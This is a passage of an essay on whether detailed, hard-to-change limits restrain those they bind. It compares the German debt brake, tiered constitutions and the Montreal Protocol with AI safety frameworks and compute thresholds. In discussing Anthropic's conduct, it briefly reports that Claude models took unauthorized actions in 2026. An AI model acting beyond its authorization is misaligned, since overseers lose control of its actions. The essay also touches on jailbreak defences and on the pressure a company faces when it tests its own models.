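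Precise wording does not restrain a party that can amend the text alone. Detailed instructions take discretion away from the people who interpret and apply them, but anyone who can rewrite the instructions regains it. Under the invented rule about Biology Test 3, the limit is 60%, so a model that scores 70% must go to outside testers. The company cannot honestly deny this, but it can raise the limit to 80% the same day. Voters can use easy amendment to tighten their control of a legislature, whereas the company can use it to loosen its own promise. AI developers mostly write and revise their own safety frameworks, so the success of detailed state constitutions is weak evidence that detailed frameworks would restrain them.

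Outsiders could not veto the change, but a detailed text would still make it easy for them to see. Anyone can see that a number has changed from 60 to 80, whereas a company may reinterpret the word "acceptable" without changing the text.

Delaware comes closest to letting legislators alone amend the constitution that binds them, but two successive legislatures must approve the change by two-thirds majorities, so voters can replace the legislators in between. In the other states, legislators cannot abolish the popular vote on amendments unless voters approve. Even a constitution designed for frequent revision therefore depends on an amendment procedure that the officials it restrains cannot change by themselves.

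## The case for fixing precise limits that are hard to change

Some people want limits that are both precise and hard to change because they expect those bound by a limit to look for ways around it. For example, a company can raise a numerical limit that is easy to change, and it can reinterpret a vague promise even if the wording is hard to amend. A numerical limit that the company cannot change by itself prevents both. It also makes a breach hard to deny, and people can only punish a breach if they agree that it happened.

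### Tied to the mast

Philosophers and economists call this kind of self-restraint precommitment, and they usually explain it with a story from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. He does beg when he hears the song, but they row on.

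The plan works because Odysseus can foresee the danger and his own change of mind, and because the crew, who control the ropes, cannot hear the song. It would have failed if he had tied the knots himself and left them loose enough to slip. But with wax in their ears, the crew would have ignored good reasons to untie him as well as bad ones, so he could not have warned them of a rock ahead.

The managers of an AI company may believe today that they would hold back a model that could help a terrorist. By the time they have such a model, a competitor may be about to release a similar one, and they will find it easy to think of reasons why the risk is tolerable. If they expect this, they may prefer to decide now and make the decision hard for themselves to reverse.

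Precommitment can also change what other people do. Rivals may be more willing to hold back if they believe the company will too, and a researcher who worries about AI may agree to work there.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany's debt brake is an unusually exact constitutional provision. In 2009 parliament amended the constitution, the Basic Law, to limit the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. The structural deficit is roughly what the government would borrow if the economy were running at its normal level, so the rule allows more borrowing in a recession. Public debt had passed 60 per cent of GDP, the ceiling in the EU's Maastricht Treaty, largely because of the cost of reunification and the financial crisis. According to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, the federal limit has applied since 2016, and from 2020 the states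 could take on no new net debt.

Applying even this number requires judgment. Officials have to estimate what the economy would produce at its normal level, and Germany's Council of Economic Experts has proposed changing the method. Parliament can also suspend the limit in an emergency.

The limit of 0.35 per cent of German GDP is tight, at about €14 billion. This is based on the figure of about €40 billion for 1 per cent of GDP in *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*, an explanation of a later amendment by the law firm Noerr. Before the pandemic, the debt brake helped bring public debt back to just below 60 per cent of GDP.

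The debt brake also restrained a government that wanted to spend more. In 2021 a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, more than four times what the brake normally allows in a year. The Christian Democratic opposition challenged this in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled the transfer unconstitutional in November 2023. The coalition's majority in parliament was not enough to get around the limit. Its parties kept quarrelling over the brake, and OSW describes how the quarrel eventually broke up the coalition.

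In March 2025 parliament loosened the brake. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democratic leader, had disavowed such a plan during that winter's election campaign, but after winning he agreed on an amendment with the outgoing chancellor, Olaf Scholz. They cited the war in Ukraine and worsening relations with the United States. They hurried the amendment through the outgoing parliament because two parties that opposed it would have had enough seats in the new one to block it. The lower house approved it by 512 votes to 206, 23 more than the required two-thirds, and the upper house followed three days later.

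Under the amendment, defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit. The exemption also covers intelligence services, the protection of information technology and aid to countries under illegal attack, according to the English text in the legal database Legislationline. The states may now borrow up to 0.35 per cent of GDP. A separate fund may borrow up to €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection, or about €42 billion a year, three times the basic federal limit. The fund is for additional investment, but this condition counts as met if the ordinary budget contains an "appropriate" share of investment. The provision therefore now depends on a general term, much like "acceptable", as well as on a number.

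### Did the limit hold?

People who favour fixed numbers can argue that the debt brake held for almost sixteen years before parliament exempted most defence spending from it. The only earlier exemption for defence was a one-off €100 billion fund in 2022, which also required a constitutional amendment. A court enforced the debt brake against a sitting government. The 0.35 per cent limit still applies to the rest of the federal budget, and politicians have found it hard to loosen it further. In July 2026, n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that a commission on further reform had apparently failed to agree and would give the finance minister three different proposals.

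Sceptics can say that the limit gave way whenever it mattered. Of the nine budget years from 2016 to 2024, the ordinary limit applied in only five, because parliament used the emergency clause for 2020 to 2023. Then, when Germany wanted to rearm, the main parties changed the constitution within weeks. The economist Robin Winkler, quoted by Courthouse News, called the result "a historic fiscal regime shift". The change also went well beyond what economists had recommended in the months before, according to Social Europe's *Germany ditches debt brake*. A rigid limit may delay small changes until a crisis forces a large one, though the war might have led to a large change under any rule.

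Each side is right about a different kind of pressure. Germany's debt brake stopped a government with an ordinary majority, but the Social Democrats, Greens and Christian Democrats could loosen it once they agreed, as a two-thirds requirement is meant to allow. These were also the parties most likely to govern under the limit, so they were themselves tempted to loosen it. They could do so without asking the voters, whose approval legislators in almost every US state would have needed.

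Some economists also dispute whether the limit was worth keeping while it lasted, blaming it for years of low public investment. Economics professors are almost evenly split on whether to change it. In a survey by the Ifo Institute in Munich, 48 per cent opposed reforming the brake, 44 per cent wanted to reform it and 6 per cent wanted to abolish it.

### Mowshowitz on broken promises

Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, looked to many people like a precommitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the promise as a binary trigger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

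The policy was less binding than that. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic broke its promises in an important way, because people had relied on them. Employees had used the policy to answer critics. In one exchange he reproduces, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this could not have read the document. Mowshowitz argues that if a promise depends on what other companies do, the company should say so prominently at the start, which is fairer to the people relying on it and gives competitors more reason to join in.

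He says that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would, and he does not argue that it should have kept the promise in all circumstances. He also thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy. Habryka goes further and calls the old policy unworkable. Both still want Anthropic to face consequences for having made the promise. If a company can break a promise without consequences, nobody has a reason to believe its next one, and governments and other AI companies will find it harder to strike deals with Anthropic.

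For the same reason, Mowshowitz rejects the company's complaint, made by Karnofsky, that people treated the policy as sacred and regarded any loosening as dishonourable. He replies that this anger was how the policy was enforced. No court could enforce it, so the fear of looking terrible was the main deterrent to breaking it. He thinks a list of goals can make a company more likely to do the right thing, but does little once the company has decided against it.

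In his second post on the revision, Mowshowitz says the old levels were meant to make Anthropic do what it had agreed to, even if this proved expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic often has to give a "strong argument" that a risk is low instead. Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if it needs to badly enough. He adds that readers who trust Anthropic should ask whether they would let OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI judge their own arguments.

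Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without a fixed line, danger could rise a little with each model, and there might never be a single moment that sets off an alarm. A precise threshold creates such a moment, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

### Karnofsky on promises that bind too well

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and then led work on the revision. He accepts that a binding promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well enough. If they didn't, the promise makes it harder to do the right thing. He now thinks good promises are harder to write than he once believed.

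Karnofsky's main example is the pause. The old policy implied that at the next levels of capability, Anthropic would have to protect its models' weights against theft by states. He thinks the company might reach those levels in about two years and could not have that protection ready in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Less careful developers would then take the lead. He also does not expect a pause to alarm the world into action, because for a long time a company may be unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. He thinks people would see a company that paused under those conditions as crying wolf.

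He also says that people who have to carry out a rigid promise may satisfy the letter of a safeguard and neglect its purpose if it seems unreasonable to them. He adds that if a safeguard does great commercial harm for a small gain in safety, managers and the wider public may turn against safety policies in general.

Karnofsky's most direct worry is the pressure on risk assessment. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to halt. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he did not want to keep testing its restraint. This is a serious problem for any precise limit when the company bound by it also does the testing, because a higher penalty for crossing the limit gives the company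 more reason to misread the results as well as to stay below it.

Mowshowitz could answer that somebody else should do the measuring. In Germany, the opposition can take the government to court over its borrowing, so the government cannot simply declare that borrowing lawful.

### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky's best evidence for hard promises is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The old policy required strong protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have its current protection without something very like that requirement. Researchers prioritised classifiers, filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because of the policy. Other staff had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints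 about harmless requests that they blocked, and get partner companies to use them. These teams had different managers and priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal.

The record on security is mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security staff and do more to protect model weights. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a file as large as a model is slow. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it included stopping sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available, while others aimed for something much easier.

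For the next level of safeguards, the threat of a pause seems to have motivated hardly anyone. The goals were so distant that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concludes that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He says he runs five kilometres faster when he chases his personal record than when he chases the world record.

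This account comes from the insider who led the change, and nobody can rerun those years with a different policy. It is still useful, partly because some of it counts against him. The two sides also explain the success with jailbreaks differently. Karnofsky credits a public goal backed by the leadership, which made any delay embarrassing. Mowshowitz thinks the threat of having to stop added pressure that embarrassment alone will not supply. Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of non-binding safety goals, should provide some evidence. Several of the goals, including fully automated investigation of attacks, have a target date of 1 January 2027.

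The old policy was a poor test of limits that are hard to change. Its higher safeguards were vague, as Williams and Freund note, and Anthropic controlled both the text and the measurements. The promise's failure is weak evidence against hard limits, since a company that wants to drop such a promise can. Critics of hard limits have better evidence from the period when the promise was in force, because it led to some misdirected effort even though it had an escape clause. A promise without one would presumably have led to more.

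### Foresight and trust

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree partly about how well anyone can set the right limit in advance, and partly about how far to trust the company's judgment when the time comes. Both questions affect whether a fixed limit is worth having, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company considers releasing 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A fixed limit would stop 8 of the dangerous models, but also 30 of the 90 safe ones, because whoever wrote it guessed wrong about what the tests would show. The company's own judgment would stop 5 of the safe models but only 4 of the dangerous ones, because of commercial pressure. The limit would prevent 4 more dangerous releases and cause 25 more needless delays, so it is worth having if a dangerous release is more than 25 ÷ 4 = 6.25 times as bad as a needless delay.

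| Assumption | Dangerous releases prevented | Extra needless delays | How many times worse a dangerous release must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Better foresight: the limit stops only 10 safe models | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Better judgment: the company stops 7 dangerous models | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Rivals would cause the same harm four times out of five | 0.8 | 25 | 31.25 |

A catastrophe would be far more than 31 times as bad as an ordinary delay, so on these figures the limit is always the better choice. Karnofsky would reject the assumption that a needless pause causes only a delay. Such a pause can itself make a catastrophe more likely if it lets a careless developer take the lead or discredits people who warn about AI. Both options then risk the same disaster, so a low tolerance for risk is no longer enough to justify the limit.

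Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, and he has a private document about what they might be. But he has little confidence that he could turn them into a precise rule, because they depend on things like the political climate and who would believe the evidence. Mowshowitz sympathises with people who cannot name every line they would refuse to cross, but thinks it a bad sign if they cannot name any. He quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who thinks sensible thresholds were extremely hard to specify years ahead. Thomas considers the outcome partly a success, since companies tried the idea voluntarily and found its faults before any legislature made it law.

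Anthropic's conduct since the revision is some evidence about its judgment. In the summer of 2026, after its models had taken unauthorised actions, the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before they could return. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

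In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt its own interests. A six-week delay does hurt the company, but it is a stretch to call it extended. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) held that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about another of Amodei's measures, an experimental wait of 14 days before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the offer amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The six-week delay shows that the company can hold back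 without a rule made years earlier. But Anthropic chose when to hold back and for how long, and a precommitment would have removed that discretion.

Karnofsky objects that a company which stops alone loses the lead. A law that applied to every developer would answer this objection, at least among the companies it covered. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development but asks for legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. The problem of foresight would remain, and a mistake in a statute would bind everyone. Karnofsky would therefore not yet write exact safeguards against the most advanced risks into law. He prefers something like drug regulation, in which developers have to make the case that their product is safe but can choose how to do so.

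Someone would still have to judge the case. Mowshowitz accepts that a government with an arbitrary veto over new models could abuse it, and he has no alternative judge to propose. Until there is a process people can trust, he wants the requirements more concrete.

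## The case for fixed duties with adjustable numbers

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about whether anyone can set the right limit years ahead. Drafters can partly avoid the question with a tiered design, which makes a duty hard to change but lets a quicker procedure change its numbers. Oklahoma's kerosene clause worked this way, since the legislature could replace the figure by statute. Germany instead made the number in its debt brake hard to change.

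### Different amendment rules for different provisions

*Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) describes constitutions in which most provisions are fairly easy to amend and a few are much harder, which lawyers also call selective entrenchment. South Africa's parliament, for example, can amend most of the constitution with two-thirds of the National Assembly, but changing the founding values, such as the rule of law and regular multi-party elections, requires three-quarters of the Assembly and the support of six provinces. Ghana's parliament can change ordinary provisions by two successive two-thirds votes, but a change to fundamental rights also needs a referendum in which at least 40 per cent of voters take part and three-quarters of those who vote agree.

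Drafters could instead make the whole text moderately hard to amend. Some evidence supports this, since countries are less likely to replace such constitutions than ones that are very easy or very hard to amend. Dixon and Landau object that a single moderate requirement can be too demanding for a technical correction and still too weak to stop a president from abolishing term limits. A formula that divides tax revenue between national and local government may prove unworkable within a few years, while a guarantee of judicial independence should rarely need revision.

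They also think an easily amended tier reduces pressure on the courts. If politicians can reverse an unwelcome ruling by amendment, they have less reason to pack the court or scrap the constitution. In 1951, when India's constitution was a year old, parliament amended it to overcome Supreme Court rulings on free speech and on reserving university places for disadvantaged groups.

### Choosing what to protect

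For each provision, drafters have to consider how often it will need updating and how much damage a bad change could do. Dixon and Landau would reserve the hard-to-amend tier for what they call the democratic minimum core, which includes free elections, independent courts and limits on presidential power. They would leave many other valuable provisions in the easy-to-amend tier, because each addition to the hard one makes the constitution more rigid.

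The amendment procedure also has to match the risk posed by the change. In California, voters can propose and adopt an "amendment" without the legislature, but a more fundamental "revision" has to go through the legislature first. The state's highest court has mostly treated changes to the structure of government as revisions, and in 2009 it upheld an amendment in which voters took away the right to same-sex marriage. Dixon and Landau think this is backwards, because voters most need to bypass legislators when they want to reform the legislature, and minorities are most at risk when a majority can vote on their rights directly.

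A supermajority requirement offers little protection when one party holds enough seats to pass amendments alone, as has sometimes happened in South Africa, and in India for much of its history. Similarly, requiring three-quarters of a company's board to approve a change does little if one faction appoints nearly all the directors. Drafters can rarely predict whether one group will dominate, so Dixon and Landau suggest adding other requirements, such as a referendum or a second vote after an election. In a 2016 referendum, Bolivians voted against letting President Evo Morales seek a fourth term, although he was personally popular.

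If the hard tier lists specific clauses, a government can work around the list. A government that cannot amend the clause on free speech, for example, can change how it regulates the media, or weaken the courts and then sue its critics for defamation. No drafter can foresee every such route, and a list that covered them all would entrench most of the constitution. Dixon and Landau therefore want the hard tier to contain a general standard, such as one that protects the constitution's "fundamental structure". They would add a few exact rules, such as a limit on presidential terms, where experience has shown a particular danger. The opposition can rally people against a forbidden third term more easily than against damage to the separation of powers.

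So not every number belongs on the tier that is easy to amend. A two-term limit means much the same after a century because it directly limits what the drafters were worried about. Koessler and colleagues give a similar example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The figure dates from at least 1988 and makes as much sense for a new kind of aircraft as for an old one. Numbers go out of date sooner when they measure a substitute for the real concern, such as the dollar value of a lawsuit or the computation used to train an AI model.

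### How changes on the easy tier can empty a duty

Ecuador's 2008 constitution has three amendment procedures. Two-thirds of the National Assembly can pass an ordinary amendment. A change to the state's fundamental structure needs both an Assembly vote and a referendum. Only a constituent assembly can restrict constitutional rights. The Constitutional Court decides which procedure a proposal requires.

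When President Rafael Correa proposed to abolish presidential term limits, his opponents wanted the court to require a referendum, which they thought they might win. In 2014 the court let him use the easiest procedure instead, partly because it reasoned that abolishing the limits gave voters more choice and so expanded their rights. Correa's allies then used that procedure to abolish them. His successor, Lenín Moreno, wanted to restore the limits. There was a real chance that the court would require a constituent assembly, the hardest procedure, because by its earlier reasoning restoring the limits would restrict voters' rights. Moreno called a referendum before the court could rule, and in 2018 the voters restored the limits.

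Colombia's constitution has no clear tiers, and its text lets the Constitutional Court review amendments only for procedural errors. But in 2010 the court blocked a referendum that would have allowed President Álvaro Uribe to seek a third consecutive term, and he accepted the ruling. Dixon and Landau attribute the difference largely to politics. Colombia's court was independent, while Correa had gained a high degree of control over Ecuador's judiciary. How well tiers work therefore depends heavily on who decides which tier a change belongs to.

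A series of small changes can also have an effect that no single change would. After winning two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, Fidesz rewrote the rules on courts and elections, and it defended each change by pointing to a similar law in another democracy. A court that compared each change separately with foreign practice could have approved them all, but the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argues that together they were devastating for electoral democracy.

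An AI law could fail in the same ways. Suppose a legislature entrenches a duty on developers of "frontier models" to keep catastrophic risk low, and lets a minister define that term. If the minister raises the training threshold in the definition from 10^25 operations to 10^30, the wording of the duty stays the same but it no longer applies to any developer. The minister could do the same less visibly by excluding some stages of training from the count, or by exempting models that a company uses only internally. Drafters who want adjustable numbers therefore have to restrict the power to adjust them, and entrench those restrictions along with the duty. South Africa and Canada both protect their amendment rules as strongly as their most protected provisions.

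### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has used adjustable numbers for almost four decades. These chemicals include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The earlier Vienna Convention of 1985 sets the general duty: its parties agree to take appropriate measures to protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer. The protocol adds a list of controlled substances and a timetable for reducing each one.

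The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its timetable by adjustment. Expert panels assess the science, environmental effects, technology and economics at least every four years. A proposed adjustment must be circulated at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

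Adding a substance to the list requires an amendment. Here too the parties first try for consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of the votes cast are enough to adopt it. But an amendment comes into force only after a set number of countries have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Amount and timing of cuts in listed substances | The list of substances |
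| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds, with majorities of both developing and other countries | Two-thirds |
| Whom it binds | All parties | Countries that ratify it |
| Example | Faster phase-out of HCFCs, 2007 | Control of HFCs, 2016 |

The quicker procedure thus requires a stricter vote, which makes sense because a country cannot avoid an adjustment by declining to ratify it. Until 1992 the two-thirds in favour also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest users more power. In practice the parties have always reached consensus.

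They used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The original timetable required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the decade. An adjustment, which took effect in March 1991, required them to stop entirely by 2000. The amendment adopted at the same meeting added other substances, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. It did not come into force until August 1992, and then only for the countries that had ratified it. In November 1992 a second adjustment brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

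The examples in the table concern two generations of replacements for CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. They were already on the list by 2007, so the parties could bring the main phase-out in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030 without ratification. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties could not control them by adjustment because they were not on the list, so they adopted an amendment in Kigali in 2016. It came into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

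Manufacturers moved from one family of chemicals to the next, and governments had to negotiate again each time, which is the weakness Dixon and Landau find in narrow lists. The slower procedure also served a purpose by letting each country decide whether to accept a new kind of obligation. Adjustments only changed the pace of an obligation it had already accepted.

The treaty had advantages that AI law lacks. Its numbers measure tonnes of the harmful substances, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, so they closely track the damage. A government that wanted a looser timetable also had to persuade most of the other governments.

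### Compute thresholds in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act similarly separates its duties from its numerical threshold. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are in the Act itself, so changing them takes new legislation. The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

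The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both mistakes. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can consider evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

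The Commission can also change the number itself by a delegated act, a measure that amends part of a law with the legislature's advance permission. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new number takes effect. Either body can also withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes.

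The EU treaties also allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. If the Commission raised the number so far that the duties applied to nobody, a challenger could argue in the EU's Court of Justice that the change was essential and did not reflect the state of the art. The possibility of such a challenge would give the duties some protection from changes to the number.

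California set a higher threshold and a slower procedure for changing it. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

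No Californian official can change these figures. The legislature has to pass a new statute, so the figures are as hard to change as the duties. The law does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must take account of federal and international thresholds, and should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify.

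### Claude models below the line

California's threshold of 10^26 operations now identifies the most capable models poorly. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, some of them considerably fewer. The models below the threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic clarified that the figures include training after the initial run, as the LessWrong user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). SB 53 counts that training too, so the comparison with its threshold is fair.

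A Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. Anthropic does not have to publish the transparency report required for each new frontier model, cover the model in its legally required safety framework, or report critical safety incidents involving it. Anthropic may still voluntarily apply its Responsible Scaling Policy to such a model.

The company itself can still be covered. A single model above 10^26 operations, even one still in training, is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above $500 million. Kaplan's word "most" is consistent with such models existing. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov read the statement as consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more. If Anthropic has trained or started training at least one model above the line, SB 53 covers the company but only some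 of its models. Otherwise, the law's duties for frontier developers do not apply to it.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion about the threshold. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower number could affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Outsiders have little way to check this, since developers usually keep their training compute secret.

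Kaplan's statement has less effect in Europe. A model trained with somewhat less than 10^26 operations can be well above the European threshold of 10^25, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. Neither threshold appears to have changed by early December 2026. The first Californian recommendations were due within weeks, but an ordinary statute passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028.

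### How much time a lower number buys

Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given level of ability by g every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could then be matched after t years with 10^26 ÷ g^t operations. That number falls to 10^25 when g^t reaches 10, which takes log 10 ÷ log g years. The rates in the table are illustrative.

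| Yearly improvement (g) | Operations needed after one year | Time until the model falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |

If the improvement is threefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of it, and half of that time could pass in California between a recommendation and a new statute.

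A lower number also catches more developers as chips become cheaper. In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks objected to a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He and McCandlish can both be right. A start-up may cross the threshold with a model far behind the frontier, while a leading developer stays below it with a dangerous one. Changing the number reduces one of these errors but increases the other. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups, but it would not address dangerous models below the threshold.

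Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. A filter can be fairly crude if somebody then tests the models it catches and can also look at ones it misses. The EU's arrangement comes closer to this than California's, because the Commission can consider capabilities directly, while SB 53 uses the compute threshold to determine where the duty applies.

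Lawmakers could also change what they measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Because loss is a result of training, it reflects some of the algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If developers made most of their progress in that stage, a limit on loss would also go out of date.

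Being able to adjust a number is therefore not enough if the measure itself may fail. The Montreal Protocol's parties cannot add a substance by adjustment, but the resulting delay was manageable because new chemicals took decades to come into wide use. The EU gave its Commission somewhat broader power, since a delegated act can add benchmarks and other indicators as well as change the threshold.

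### Adding rules as regulators learn

A law can also start with few numbers and add more later. Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers first require AI developers to follow high-level principles, with rules only for some requirements. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build the expertise needed for this oversight. Over time, more of the requirements would probably become rules.

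They consider nine safety practices, and for each they ask how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. The practices are:

- scaling up capabilities responsibly
- evaluating models and having testers attack them
- reporting information about models
- securing model weights and other assets
- providing a way to report vulnerabilities
- marking AI-generated material
- giving priority to research on AI risks
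- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controlling and auditing training data

How soon a practice should become a detailed rule depends on how well people understand it. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. On those assumptions, the two kinds of reporting are the strongest candidates for early rules, because a legislature can name a recipient and a deadline without knowing which test will best detect a dangerous model. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Basic security controls could also become rules fairly early, since other industries have long experience with them. Exact rules for evaluations, capability thresholds and safeguards against misuse would have to wait until experts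 agree on what works. A duty to prioritize safety research may always need some judgment, though a legislature could set a minimum budget.

Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Developers would therefore propose the details of how to meet a principle, and someone else would check whether the proposal was good enough. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. Once regulators have more expertise and information, they can write more of the rules themselves.

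The EU has partly adopted this approach. The AI Act states the duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes ways to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from developers and others, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. California leaves the details to each developer's framework. It does not require an independent audit of whether the framework is adequate, so it lacks the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

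They acknowledge that people who reject their assumptions have reason to want more rules sooner. Mowshowitz, for instance, doubts that companies will judge their own arguments honestly. If regulators cannot assess a developer's practices, a principle leaves the developer to interpret its own duty. But regulators with so little expertise would also struggle to write good rules, so building their expertise first makes sense under either approach.

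The plan also depends on knowledge catching up with the technology. McCandlish expects that AI will take over more of the research into better algorithms, and that capabilities may then improve faster even if training runs do not grow much. Technical rules would then go out of date sooner, and regulators might never reach the stage where they could safely write many of them. Faster progress would affect deadlines for reporting an incident much less, because they do not depend on how a model was trained.

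## Whether detail causes amendment: US states and national constitutions

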